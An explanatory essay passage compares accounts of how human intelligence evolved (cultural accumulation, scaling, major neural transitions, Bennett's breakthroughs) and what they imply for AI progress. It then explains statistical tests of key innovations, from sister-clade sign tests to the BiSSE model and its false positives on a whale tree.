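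Henrich suggests that living on the ground got human ancestors past this point. It freed their hands, let them find tools that others had dropped, and forced them into larger groups for protection against predators. Pair bonds and wider family ties then provided helpers for slow-growing children. Henrich admits that this story is speculative, but it resembles the combinations of traits and circumstances that biologists describe.

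### The cultural brain hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model and simulation of the process. Henrich was one of the team. Each simulated individual has:

- a brain size, which limits how much it can know and also makes it more likely to die, because brains are expensive
- an amount of useful knowledge, which makes it less likely to die
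- a tendency to learn from others instead of alone
- a tendency to learn from adults other than its parents, and some skill at picking the best-informed ones

Offspring inherit everything on this list except the knowledge, with small mutations. An individual who learns alone gains knowledge in proportion to its brain size. One who learns from another individual gets most of what that individual knows, and the rest is lost in transmission. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members, which gives the young more individuals to learn from. Knowledge therefore raises both survival and group size, which makes it worth having a brain that can hold more.

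In most runs the loop weakens, and the population settles at a moderate brain size. The loop accelerates only along what the researchers call a narrow evolutionary pathway. Copying has to be accurate, individuals have to be good enough at learning alone to discover things worth copying, and the environment has to reward knowledge enough to outweigh the disadvantages of larger brains. It also helps if reproduction is not concentrated in a few individuals.

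This would explain why such a species is rare, without requiring a new kind of brain. But a simulation can only show that the process is possible, not that our ancestors met these conditions. Selection in the model can also act on the tendency to copy, so the model allows for changes in the brain besides size.

### Hanson's threshold

A calculation illustrates Hanson's claim that culture is beneficial only past a threshold. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the knowledge it inherits and adds one unit of its own. Total knowledge, *K*, stops growing when the amount lost, (1 − *f*) × *K*, equals the one unit added, which happens at *K* = 1/(1 − *f*).

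| Fraction kept | Knowledge that accumulates (units) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising the fraction from 0.90 to 0.99, an increase of only 10%, produces ten times as much knowledge. Nobody needs to be more inventive, since each generation still adds one unit.

The total rises steeply in this example, but there is no true threshold below perfect copying. A threshold appears if people also build on what they inherit. Suppose each generation adds to its surviving knowledge an amount equal to 5% of what it inherited. With *f* = 0.94, knowledge still levels off at 100 units. With *f* = 0.96, it grows by at least 1% per generation and never levels off. Two populations with almost identical minds could therefore differ in whether their knowledge keeps growing.

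In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson suggests that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges made that culture more useful. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers, but chimpanzees could not copy humans, so chimpanzees could have fallen behind even if their brain architecture was not very different from ours.

If human success came from crossing a threshold once, better minds might not bring a second jump of the same size. Yudkowsky accepts that such a threshold may have existed but doubts that humans are far past it. AI systems could transfer complete skills to one another, which people cannot do. He also asks why printing brought such large gains if speech and writing had already taken people across the threshold. The calculation partly supports him, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply knowledge by ten again.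 But more knowledge need not bring proportionally more power, and Yudkowsky grants that the first small step in sharing knowledge might be worth more than all the later ones.

### Hanson's five reasons

Hanson also gives five reasons to think powerful architectural insights are rare. One comes from research on innovation, which finds that most of the value lies in many small improvements. Innovations useful for a wide range of tasks are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that improved all of it would be very unusual.

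Hanson also argues that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately make it larger. He infers that any early change in the brain must mainly have helped people to spread innovations.

The remaining three reasons concern AI research as it stood in 2011:

- Older researchers thought that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones.
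- Doug Lenat wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.
- Most successes came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods harder, or when a team combined many small contributions, as with Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program.

These reasons vary in strength. The population argument depends on prehistoric numbers that nobody knows well. A rearrangement of old ideas can still be a large advance. Hanson admits that Cyc, Lenat's later program, contained a great deal of knowledge but still did not learn fast. The argument from innovation research seems the strongest of the five, but it describes the usual case, and Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is an exception.

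### Why brains did not grow sooner

Yudkowsky's main objection to the size account is that evolution should have taken much less time if it was only enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain. He is right that selection can change brain size quickly. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) studied guppy lines bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain size, with matching differences in the number of neurons.

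But wild animals have to find the energy for a larger brain. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about six kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or around 520 for a human brain. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many neurons as humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain*. An ape with a human-sized brain would therefore need roughly 350 extra kilocalories every day. Herculano-Houzel thinks that apes could not get this much extra energy from a raw diet, and that cooking removed the limit.

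A large head also makes birth dangerous, and a large brain takes years to grow and train, during which other people must feed the child. Yudkowsky accepts the danger at birth but does not think that humans are right at the limit of head size, since some people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains.

These drawbacks of larger brains could explain why brains grew slowly even if size was all that mattered, so the objection is not decisive. They also suggest that brains could grow only when something made the extra tissue useful enough to outweigh them. That could have been the better algorithms Yudkowsky describes, or the know-how Henrich describes, which gave a larger brain more to learn.

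### Is the capacity for culture a key innovation?

If a small rise in the fraction of knowledge retained made the difference, something must have caused that rise, and it might have been a new ability such as language or precise imitation. Such an ability would be a key innovation in the ecological sense, and would probably involve a change in the brain's architecture too. The two views would then be much more similar than they first appear.

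In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did far better at learning from others. Their advantage looks like a special ability for culture, because a general advantage should also have appeared in the other tasks.

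Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that greater general capacity could show up first in social learning. An animal that learns slowly can make up for it by practising alone, but not when it learns by watching, because it has to keep up with another's pace and may see an action only once or twice. The fraction could also have risen because people lived in larger and more tolerant groups, without any change in the brain.

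Human brains probably changed in ways that made culture easier, given how hard language is for apes. Hanson and Yudkowsky would still expect different things from AI. A change that mainly improved copying would be of little use to machines, which already copy files perfectly. But if the change improved thinking itself, AI researchers might still have a similar discovery to make.

### The scaling hypothesis

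The counterpart of this view in AI is the scaling hypothesis. The writer Gwern Branwen set out a strong version in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In this version, once researchers have a general architecture that keeps working as it grows, more sophisticated abilities will emerge as they train larger networks on more data and more varied tasks, without further insights into design. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that in chess, speech recognition and other fields, general methods that exploit cheaper computation had repeatedly beaten systems with researchers' own knowledge built in.

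The parallel with human evolution is fairly close. A network's parameters correspond to the connections in a brain, and its training data to culture. A system trained on a large share of what people have written acquires in months knowledge that took them thousands of years to accumulate. On this view, there is no reason to expect it to repeat the sudden human rise, because it starts past the cultural threshold. It would still have to add to that knowledge, as each human generation does.

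Architecture still matters under this hypothesis, which requires a design that scales well, much as the primate brain could gain neurons without spreading them thinly. Supporters can therefore accept that AI needed a few insights in the past and still disagree with Byrnes about whether it needs another.

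## The view that intelligence needed a long series of separate changes

The dispute over whether brains or culture made humans so capable concerns the few million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Some researchers start much earlier, with the first nervous systems, and attribute human intelligence to several changes over roughly 600 million years. They think humans inherited most of what makes general intelligence possible from animals that were not very intelligent.

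### Five ways for information to flow

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes that nervous systems went through at least five major transitions. The idea of a major transition comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which identified a few changes, such as the origin of multicellular life, that altered what could evolve afterwards. Barron and colleagues define a transition as a change in how information flows through a nervous system, not a new ability. At first the change may only make an animal more efficient at what it already did, but its descendants can evolve abilities that could not have evolved before.

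The transitions produced five kinds of nervous system:

1. **Decentralised.** Hydras, jellyfish and corals have a net of nerve cells but no brain. The net coordinates a body faster than drifting chemicals can, and it allows simple learning, such as ceasing to react to a harmless touch.
2. **Centralised.** Flatworms and nematodes (roundworms) have a brain in the head. Signals flow mainly one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles. Because the brain combines several senses, worms can generalise and can learn that a cue matters only in a certain context.
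3. **Recurrent.** In insects, signals also loop back to earlier stages. Information can therefore outlast the stimulus, which gives insects a working memory and lets them learn how events at different times are related.
4. **Laminated.** In vertebrates and in cephalopods, such as octopuses, several looping systems run in parallel and influence one another. The animal can use the same information for different purposes and predict the results of an action over different timescales.
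5. **Reflective.** Humans can represent the flow of information in their own minds and change it to suit a task, roughly as a computer program can rewrite its own code. Barron and colleagues link this to language, but they do not say which came first.

Each transition needs an immediate benefit, because natural selection cannot favour a change for helping distant descendants. Barron and colleagues suggest that the benefit was usually efficiency. A recurrent network can pass a signal through the same cells several times, whereas a one-way network needs more layers of cells, which use energy all the time. They offer this as a possible history, since brains do not fossilise.

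They also deny that the transitions form a ladder with humans at the top. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain, and a honeybee needs only a few short flights to learn its way around.

The same three researchers and two colleagues tested part of the scheme in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues, 2025). They trained artificial neural networks on invented grammars, controlling for network size. Recurrent networks could process kinds of input that one-way networks could not, and they did much better on the most complex grammars. They were also harder to train, which might have made the transition difficult for evolution. Laminated networks did no better than others. These results support the third transition but not the fourth, although learning a grammar may not require the parallel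 processing that laminated brains are supposed to excel at.

### Bennett's five breakthroughs

Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who taught himself neuroscience, follows only the lineage that led to humans. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), he defines a breakthrough as one new capability that required many physical changes and had many uses. He compares it to the arrival of electricity in houses. Electricians had to install cables, switches and circuit boards, since a switch has no use without the rest. People then used the current for reading at night, heating and telephoning.

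| Breakthrough | First animals to have it | Main physical changes | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side) | Two-sided body; a first brain, with neurons that class stimuli as good or bad; connections that change with experience; chemicals that prolong a behaviour | Finding food, escaping danger |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Pallium (from which the mammalian cortex evolved), basal ganglia, tectum, cerebellum | Learning by trial and error, timing, navigating by a mental map |
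| Simulating | Early mammals | Neocortex | Imagining a route before taking it, remembering past events, considering what might have been |
| Mentalising | Early primates | Two new regions of neocortex | Working out what others know, learning skills by watching, preparing for future needs |
| Speaking | Early humans | New connections between language areas and the basal ganglia | Language, music |

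A nematode steers with only 302 neurons. It moves forward when the smell of food grows stronger and turns when it fades. It needs a brain because signals conflict. Nematodes avoid copper, but in experiments a worm is more likely to cross a copper barrier to reach food if it is hungry or the smell is strong.

Reinforcing adds prediction. In vertebrates, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If an animal expects two units of food and finds five, the difference is +3, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If it finds none, the difference is −2. An animal can only be surprised by an absence if it knows when to expect something, so Bennett thinks learning from absences depended on a sense of time.

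In Bennett's account, each breakthrough was possible only because of the one before. Simulating lets an animal learn from actions it only imagines. Mentalising applies the same process to minds, including the animal's own future mind, so the animal can collect food before it is hungry. Speaking depends on mentalising because a speaker has to judge what a listener already knows.

### How Bennett dates an ability

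Brains leave few fossils, so Bennett infers when abilities evolved from the animals that have them today. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, places the origin of an ability in the early members of a group if the evidence favours three conditions:

- **In-group:** varied species that branched off early within the group have the ability, and they produce it with brain structures inherited from a common ancestor.
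- **Out-group:** relatives outside the group lack the ability or produce it with unrelated structures. Alternatively, the simplest family history is one in which early members of the group put an older structure to this new use.
- **Stem-group:** the ability would have been useful to the group's earliest members in the places where they lived.

Navigation by a mental map is an example. Fish can find a new route to a goal from many starting points. In mammals, the hippocampus is the centre of spatial memory. Goldfish with damage to the corresponding brain region can no longer learn locations, though they can still learn to follow cues. Reptiles have a similar ability and a corresponding brain region, so vertebrates meet the in-group condition.

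Ants and bees seem to lack such maps. In one experiment, ants learned to walk to food by one path and home by another. When researchers put a homebound ant on the outbound path, it got lost, although it could have followed that path back home. In another, a bee learned to push a cap in the middle of a plate to reach food. When researchers moved that cap to the edge and put a new one over food in the middle, the bee went to the old cap, because it had learned what to push rather than where the food was. As for the stem-group condition, the first vertebrates may have lived in shallow water, with landmarks to remember and large predators to escape. Bennett concludes that mental maps evolved in early vertebrates.

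Some researchers think bees do have maps. Bennett replies that such maps would depend on a part of the insect brain that evolved separately, so they would not change the date for the human lineage. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the date depend on judgements about which brain structures share an origin, and biologists sometimes disagree about those. The stem-group condition adds little, since it is easy to think of a use for almost any ability.

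The out-group condition often depends on failures to find an ability, and a single new experiment can overturn such a result. Bennett dates associative learning, in which an animal links one event with another, to early bilaterians. He knew of one report of it in a sea anemone, which is not a bilaterian, but noted that later work had not replicated it. Two years later, Barron and colleagues included sea anemones among the animals that can learn this way. If they are right, the ability may be older than the first brains.

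### Tooby's many specialised programs

In its summary of Barron, Halina and Klein's project, the Templeton World Charity Foundation presents their five transitions as a third way between two older explanations. One is that cognition is simple learning, limited by brain size and body type. The other, which evolutionary psychologists have often favoured, is that cognition is a collection of custom-made modules.

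John Tooby, an anthropologist who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued in the short essay *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that any program which makes a mind clever in one domain makes it stupid in others. The world is vast and brains are tiny, so evolution kept shortcuts that work well in one domain by ignoring nearly everything else. A program for reading emotions in faces, for example, might also detect emotions in the fronts of cars. Tooby concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, and that minds become more general by adding different programs that make up for one another's blind spots.

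Combining the programs is itself a problem, because the brain has to choose which one to run, settle conflicts between them and translate information from one to another. Tooby once found himself halfway up a cliff, driven to climb to safety by one program and terrified of falling because of another. Translation alone could be a large task, since a hundred programs form 4,950 pairs, but with a common format each program would need only one translator. A late improvement in how programs work together could therefore have made many old ones far more useful, so a decisive change is possible even on this view.

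Deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, poses a serious problem for Tooby's view. The same basic training method has produced systems that recognise images, play games and write, without anyone supplying a separate program for each subject. *The New Associationism* (2026) says this fulfils a promise that neural network researchers made in the 1980s, but attributes the successes to particular designs rather than to neural networks in general. Trained networks may well contain many specialised parts, much as Tooby imagined, but if training can create them, neither evolution nor an engineer has to provide them one by one.

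### How many steps were there?

Barron and colleagues count five steps, as does Bennett, but the steps are different. Bennett places two breakthroughs, simulating and mentalising, between the first vertebrates and the first apes, where Barron and colleagues place no transitions. Barron and colleagues count the recurrent brain as a separate step, but Bennett does not.

Bennett's own work supports more than one count of the changes. The table lists about a dozen physical changes, and his second 2021 paper dates 13 abilities. His set of slides, *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, lists ten milestones at which brains changed and places the cerebellum one milestone after the rest of the early vertebrate brain. The changes behind reinforcing may therefore have evolved at different times, as the parts of bird flight did.

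The total could also be smaller. Bennett writes that mentalising is "computationally the same as simulating" and differs only in what the new regions are connected to. In his slides, he attributes language to a set of instincts for learning it and notes that chimpanzees have the same language areas in the neocortex. If only new ways of learning count, perhaps three of the five steps remain, the last of which came with the first mammals. That would fit Byrnes's idea of a simple core in the cortex. But someone who counted every useful change in wiring could easily reach thirty.

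Other researchers divide the history differently. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero", when cells in early animals began to coordinate their behaviour before neurons existed. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, compares Barron and colleagues' list of five transitions with another list of five by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who count new kinds of learning instead of new structures. Critics have called Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list of transitions arbitrary. Saberi thinks that a list is not arbitrary if a single definition covers every item and a specific evolutionary process explains them, and that both lists of five meet these conditions. But a single definition does not determine how finely to divide the history, and Barron and colleagues acknowledge that many other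 structural changes might qualify.

AI has also influenced the choice of steps. In the interview *BI 181 Max Bennett* (Brain Inspired, 2023), Bennett says that he compared animal abilities and brain changes with concepts from AI, and that any such approximation involves deciding what to leave out. Reinforcing and simulating correspond to two established methods of machine learning. The greater risk is therefore that his list favours mechanisms AI researchers already understand, rather than whatever AI lacks. A method that the brain uses but nobody has invented would be hard to recognise as a breakthrough. Ginsburg and Jablonka's list also includes imagination and symbols, which is some reassurance, though Jablonka has been one of Bennett's mentors.

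The exact number of steps is therefore mostly a matter of convention. There is better support for the claim that human intelligence depends on many older changes, some of which other animals share. The number of steps also does not measure how improbable each one was, which is what matters in the "hard-steps" model of how rarely intelligence evolves.

### What a long series would mean for AI

If this view is right, AI researchers need several insights, and having most of them may not yield most of the ability. Suppose five components each multiply the range of problems a system can solve by ten. A system with four can solve only a tenth of what the complete system can, and one with three can solve a hundredth. If each component instead added an equal amount, four would yield 80% of the complete system's range. Bennett's account is closer to the multiplying case, because each breakthrough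 makes use of the earlier ones. Ordinary computers already have one component that does little alone. As Barron and colleagues point out, these computers can modify their own programs, which is the defining feature of the reflective stage.

A long series could still end in a sudden jump. Only the last step on either list separates humans from chimpanzees, so someone who accepts five steps can agree with Yudkowsky that a small change made the difference between the two species. They would disagree about what this means for machines. Early humans inherited the results of the earlier steps, while AI researchers have to find those steps or substitutes for them. A forecast therefore depends on how many insights are still missing rather than on the total number.

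It is hard to say how many of the breakthroughs AI still lacks, because AI has not followed the order of evolution. *Cognition spaces* (2026) places artificial systems high in computational complexity but low in agency, which in animals includes keeping themselves alive. Language models learned to write without first steering a body through the world, which should not have worked if speaking required all the earlier breakthroughs. Perhaps the models picked up substitutes for those breakthroughs from human text, or perhaps engineers can ignore an order that evolution had to follow. In the first case, the lists could still help researchers find what is missing, but in the second they are a poor guide to what AI needs next.

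## How biologists test whether one trait caused a radiation

Each of these accounts attributes human success to particular changes. Since the late 1980s, biologists have developed statistical tests for similar claims about species-rich groups. Most compare numbers of species, so they apply to key innovations under the diversification definition.

### Mechanism and comparison

In 1995, Stephen Heard and David Hauser reviewed claims that a single trait caused a radiation, and argued that a convincing case needs two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence of an ecological mechanism by which the trait helps lineages split or survive. The second is a comparative test of whether lineages with the trait have diversified more than similar lineages without it. Both are needed because a plausible mechanism may not have affected diversification, and a comparison may pick up the effect of some other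 trait. Heard and Hauser found that few hypotheses at the time had either kind of support.

They sorted the possible mechanisms into three classes:

- The trait lets a lineage enter a new adaptive zone.
- The trait raises fitness, so that one clade can replace another.
- The trait makes lineages more likely to specialise, in how they reproduce or in how they live. Columbines, for example, have long spurs that hold nectar. Populations whose spurs suit different pollinators may stop interbreeding and become separate species.

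Testing whether a trait let a clade enter an empty ecological zone requires different evidence from testing whether it helped the clade replace another. If one clade replaced another, the second should have declined as the first spread, but a clade that entered an empty zone need not have caused any other clade to decline. General intelligence would have opened a new zone, and perhaps also led to replacement if it helped modern humans replace Neanderthals.

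### Comparing sister clades

Simpson's theory of adaptive zones is hard to refute when applied after the fact, because every large group has some unusual feature that could be credited for its size. Mitter, Farrell and Wiegmann (1988), in *The phylogenetic study of adaptive zones*, avoided this problem by choosing the way of life first. They picked feeding on higher plants, which evolved independently in many insect lineages, and compared each plant-eating clade with a sister clade that had kept the older diet. If eating plants speeds up diversification, the plant-eaters should usually have more species than their equally old sister clades. Pairs that do not overlap on the tree are independent observations because they have separate histories, as *Diversification Rate is Associated with Rate of Molecular Evolution in Ray-Finned Fish* explains.

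One pair of sister clades proves very little, because chance alone produces large differences in species number. Suppose that every lineage is always equally likely to be the next to split. Then all 99 ways of dividing 100 species between two sister clades, from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1, are equally likely. Twenty of them are at least as uneven as 90 to 10, so a ninefold or greater difference arises by chance about one time in five.

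Mitter and colleagues compared 13 pairs of clades, and the plant-eating clade had more species in 11 of them. They used a sign test to calculate the probability of plant-eaters doing at least this well by chance. If diet made no difference, each pair would be like a fair coin toss, and 13 tosses have 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely outcomes. The plant-eating clade has more species in all 13 pairs in one of these outcomes, in exactly 12 pairs in 13 outcomes, and in exactly 11 pairs in 78 outcomes. That makes 92 outcomes, so the probability is 92/8,192, or about 0.011.

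This is a one-tailed test, since it counts only results that favour plant-eaters. It is appropriate here because the hypothesis specified the direction of the effect from the start. A two-tailed test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability to about 0.022. Both probabilities are below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so a clade with one extra species counts as much as a clade with 100,000 extra. This discards information, but it stops one enormous clade from determining the result. According to *Ants Sow the Seeds of Global Diversification in Flowering Plants*, some early tests that used the sizes were biased by very large differences and produced false positives too often.

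The number of pairs limits what the test can show. If all *n* pairs agree, the one-tailed probability is (1/2)ⁿ and the two-tailed probability is twice that:

| Pairs, all agreeing | One-tailed probability | Two-tailed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) point out in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* that a two-tailed sign test needs at least six pairs of clades to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Five are enough for a one-tailed test. In *Herbivory increases diversification across insect clades*, Wiens, Lapoint and Whiteman (2015) compared five pairs of insect orders, and in every pair the order with the larger share of plant-eaters had more species (p = 0.031). They also found a significant association across 53 pairs of insect clades, though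 not among beetles alone.

Six pairs are a bare minimum. If a trait promotes diversification, and the clade with the trait has more species than the other clade in its pair three times out of four, all six pairs would agree only 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of the time, so the test would usually miss the effect. Getting more pairs requires a trait that has evolved independently many times, and most of the traits that people find interesting haven't done so.

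### Biases in the comparison

Sister clades rarely divide neatly into those with a trait and those without it. Only about 26% of beetle species eat plants, but beetles count as the plant-eating side in the comparison of orders because the share is smaller in their sister order. Biologists who want purer clades have to look further up the tree, where there may be several reasonable ways to choose the pairs.

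Ng and Smith (2014), in *How traits shape trees*, describe two further limitations. The method compares only the final numbers of species, so it cannot show whether a trait made lineages split more often or die out less often. It also requires biologists to be confident about where on the tree the trait changed. If a trait arises repeatedly but soon drives its lineages to extinction, most of those lineages will be missing from a tree of living species, and a biologist working from that tree will count far fewer origins than there were.

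The timing of a new trait causes a subtler bias in comparisons of sister clades. A trait usually appears some time after the two lineages separate, and every species in a clade will inherit it only if it appears before the clade's first surviving split. Clades whose species all have a new trait therefore tend to have started splitting late, and they have fewer species for that reason alone. Käfer and Mousset (2014), in *Standard Sister Clade Comparison Fails when Testing Derived Character States*, showed that sister clades shouldn't be expected to have equal numbers of species even when the trait has no effect. They re-examined flowering plants with separate male and female individuals. Earlier work had concluded that separate sexes slow diversification, but once Käfer and Mousset corrected for the delay, these clades seemed to have more species than expected.

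This bias works against key innovations, so if anything it should have made the test of plant-eating insects too strict. Simulations in *Confounding Asymmetries in Evolutionary Diversification and Character Change* (Maddison, 2006) showed that unequal rates of trait change can look like unequal rates of speciation, and vice versa, which can instead bias a test in favour of key innovations.

A trait can become equally common whether or not it affects diversification. Suppose lineages gain a trait at a rate of 0.03 per million years and lose it at 0.01, and the trait has no effect on diversification. In the long run, 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01), or 75%, of species will have it. Now suppose gains and losses both occur at 0.01, but the trait raises the diversification rate by 0.027. The share again settles at about 75%, because at that point faster diversification adds 0.027 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.005 to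 the share per million years, which balances the excess of losses over gains, 0.01 × 0.75 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005.

Two different histories therefore produce the same count. Comparing sister clades does not remove the problem, because if lineages gain a trait easily, a clade with many branches has many chances to gain it, and the clades that lack it entirely will tend to be small.

Maddison called for methods that estimate diversification and character change together, but left open how well such methods could separate the two. Paradis (2008) was more optimistic, arguing in *Asymmetries in phylogenetic diversification and character change can be untangled* that proper use of recent statistical methods might help. The number of species with a trait cannot show whether it promoted speciation, but the tree also contains information about when branches split. If a trait promotes speciation, branches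 that have it should split at shorter intervals.

### The BiSSE model

Maddison, Midford and Otto (2007), in *Estimating a Binary Character's Effect on Speciation and Extinction*, devised a model that uses the whole tree. They called it BiSSE, for binary-state speciation and extinction, because it deals with a trait that has two states. State 0 might be a small body and state 1 a large one. The model has six rates:

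| Event | Rate in state 0 | Rate in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation | λ₀ | λ₁ |
| Extinction | μ₀ | μ₁ |
| Change to the other state | q₀₁ | q₁₀ |

A rate of 0.1 per million years means that a lineage has about a 0.001 chance of undergoing the event in any 10,000-year period.

The likelihood of a set of six rates is the probability that evolution at those rates would have produced the observed tree, with the observed states in its living species. A computer tries many sets of rates and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. Nobody knows what state each ancestor was in, or how many lineages died out without trace, so the calculation has to include every possibility. It does this by starting from the living species and working back in time.

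At each point on a branch, the computer keeps track of two probabilities for a lineage in state 0:

- *D*₀ is the probability that the lineage would give rise to exactly the part of the tree that descends from that point.
- *E*₀ is the probability that the lineage would leave no living descendants at all.

*D*₁ and *E*₁ are the same probabilities for a lineage in state 1. For a living species in state 0, *D*₀ starts at 1 and *D*₁ at 0, because its state is known. *E*₀ and *E*₁ both start at 0, because no time remains in which to die out.

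The computer then moves back along the branch by a very short step and asks what a lineage in state 0 could have done during that step and still produced what we see. It could have done nothing. It could have changed to state 1 and continued from there. Or it could have split in two, with one of the daughter lineages later dying out, which is why the tree shows no split. Adding up these possibilities gives the rate at which *D*₀ changes with time *t* before the present:

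d*D*₀/d*t* = −(λ₀ + μ₀ + q₀₁)*D*₀ + q₀₁*D*₁ + 2λ₀*E*₀*D*₀

The first term subtracts the cases where something happened during the step. The second adds back the changes of state, and the third adds back the hidden splits, multiplied by 2 because either daughter could be the one that died out.

*E*₀ has a similar equation:

d*E*₀/d*t* = μ₀ − (λ₀ + μ₀ + q₀₁)*E*₀ + q₀₁*E*₁ + λ₀*E*₀²

A lineage leaves no descendants if it dies out at once (μ₀), if it changes state and dies out later, or if it splits and both daughter lineages die out (the squared term). Swapping the 0s and 1s gives the equations for state 1.

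For example, take a living species in state 0, with a speciation rate of 0.1 per million years, an extinction rate of 0.03 and a rate of 0.01 for changes in either direction. After one step of 100,000 years back in time, *D*₀ has fallen from 1 to about 1 − 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.986. *D*₁ has risen from 0 to 0.001, because the species could have been in state 1 at that time and changed since. *E*₀ has risen to 0.003. Maddison and colleagues found no exact formula that solves all the equations, so the computer takes hundreds of such steps along an average branch.

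Where two branches meet, the computer combines their values. A common ancestor in state 0 must have split, and each daughter must have produced its own part of the tree, so the new *D*₀ is the product of the two branches' *D*₀ values and λ₀. This assumes that a lineage never changes state at the moment it splits. The calculation continues down the ancestor's own branch and ends at the root with one value for each state. Maddison and colleagues average the two values, weighting each by how common its state would become in the long run at the given rates.

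To test whether a trait affects speciation, researchers fit the model twice, once letting the two speciation rates, λ₀ and λ₁, differ and once forcing them to be equal. The first version always fits at least as well, so researchers use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the natural logarithms of the two likelihoods. If the speciation rates are equal and there is enough data, it should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

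Maddison and colleagues tried the test on simulated trees of 500 species. When one state of the trait doubled the speciation rate, the test detected the difference in 58% of trees. It detected a doubled extinction rate in only 21%. When the trait changed in one direction at half the rate of the other, the test detected the difference in 16%. They suspected the test would generally need large trees, because many histories can lead to similar results.

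Extinction rates remain hard to estimate with these methods because a tree of living species contains only indirect evidence of the species that died out. *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models* (do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath, 2025) reports simulations with 100 living species each, in which BiSSE tended to estimate extinction rates close to zero. Adding fossils made the estimates more accurate, but it did not stop the model from linking speciation to traits that had no effect on it. Hidden-state models are designed to address that problem.

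BiSSE nevertheless has advantages over comparing sister clades. Biologists can use it on clades in which only some species have the trait, and they don't have to decide beforehand where the trait changed. It also allows for unequal rates of gain and loss. Biologists have extended it to traits with more than two states, to continuous measurements such as body length and to geographical ranges, and they have applied these models to groups as different as nightshades and fungi.

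Maddison and colleagues warned that a significant result means that either the trait or another trait found in the same lineages appears to affect diversification. They thought this ambiguity mattered little if the trait was scattered widely over the tree, since another trait would be unlikely to show the same pattern by coincidence. It would matter a great deal if all the species with the trait belonged to a single clade.

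### Body size in whales

Rabosky and Goldberg used the model to test whether body size affects how quickly whales, including dolphins, form new species. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this before. They took a dated tree of 87 living species and found body lengths for 73 of them. They classed species longer than the median of 3.52 metres as large and the rest as small. This made the two states about equally common, which helps because BiSSE works poorly when one state is rare.

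They compared two versions of the model. Both allowed whales to become larger at a different rate from that at which they became smaller, so neither confused a trend in body size with a difference in speciation. Both also assumed that large and small whales die out at the same rate. They differed only in whether large and small whales could have different speciation rates. Rabosky and Goldberg corrected for the species without measurements and obtained these results:

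| Version | Rates to estimate | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation rates equal | 4 | −258.2 |
| Speciation rates free to differ | 5 | −255.4 |

The difference is 2.8, so the data are about 16 (e^2.8) times as probable under the best version with different speciation rates. Doubling 2.8 gives a test statistic of 5.6, well above the significance threshold of 3.84. If body size were unrelated to speciation, a value at least this high should occur only about 2% of the time (P = 0.02). By the usual standards of the field, small whales form new species faster than large ones, either because of their size or because of something correlated with it.

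## Why these tests find causes that are not there

The body-size result was the first half of an experiment. In the second half, Rabosky and Goldberg asked whether a trait with no effect on speciation would pass the same test on the same tree.

### Invented traits on the whale tree

Rabosky and Goldberg simulated traits evolving along the branches of the real whale tree. Each trait switched at random between two states and was neutral, meaning that it did not influence speciation or extinction. They used four rates of change. At the slowest, a lineage had about a 1% chance of changing between the root of the tree and the present, and at the fastest, it changed about ten times. They made 100 traits at each rate and kept only those whose rarer state occurred in at least a quarter of the species.

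About 5% of neutral traits should pass a sound test at the 0.05 level by chance. More than 77% of these 400 did, and 58% passed at the much stricter 0.001 level. As a control, Rabosky and Goldberg repeated the exercise on simulated trees of the same size in which every lineage split at the same constant rate, and exactly 5% of traits passed.

The probability for body size was 0.02, and more than half of the invented traits had a stronger association with speciation than body size did. Body size may still affect speciation in whales, but this test is not evidence that it does.

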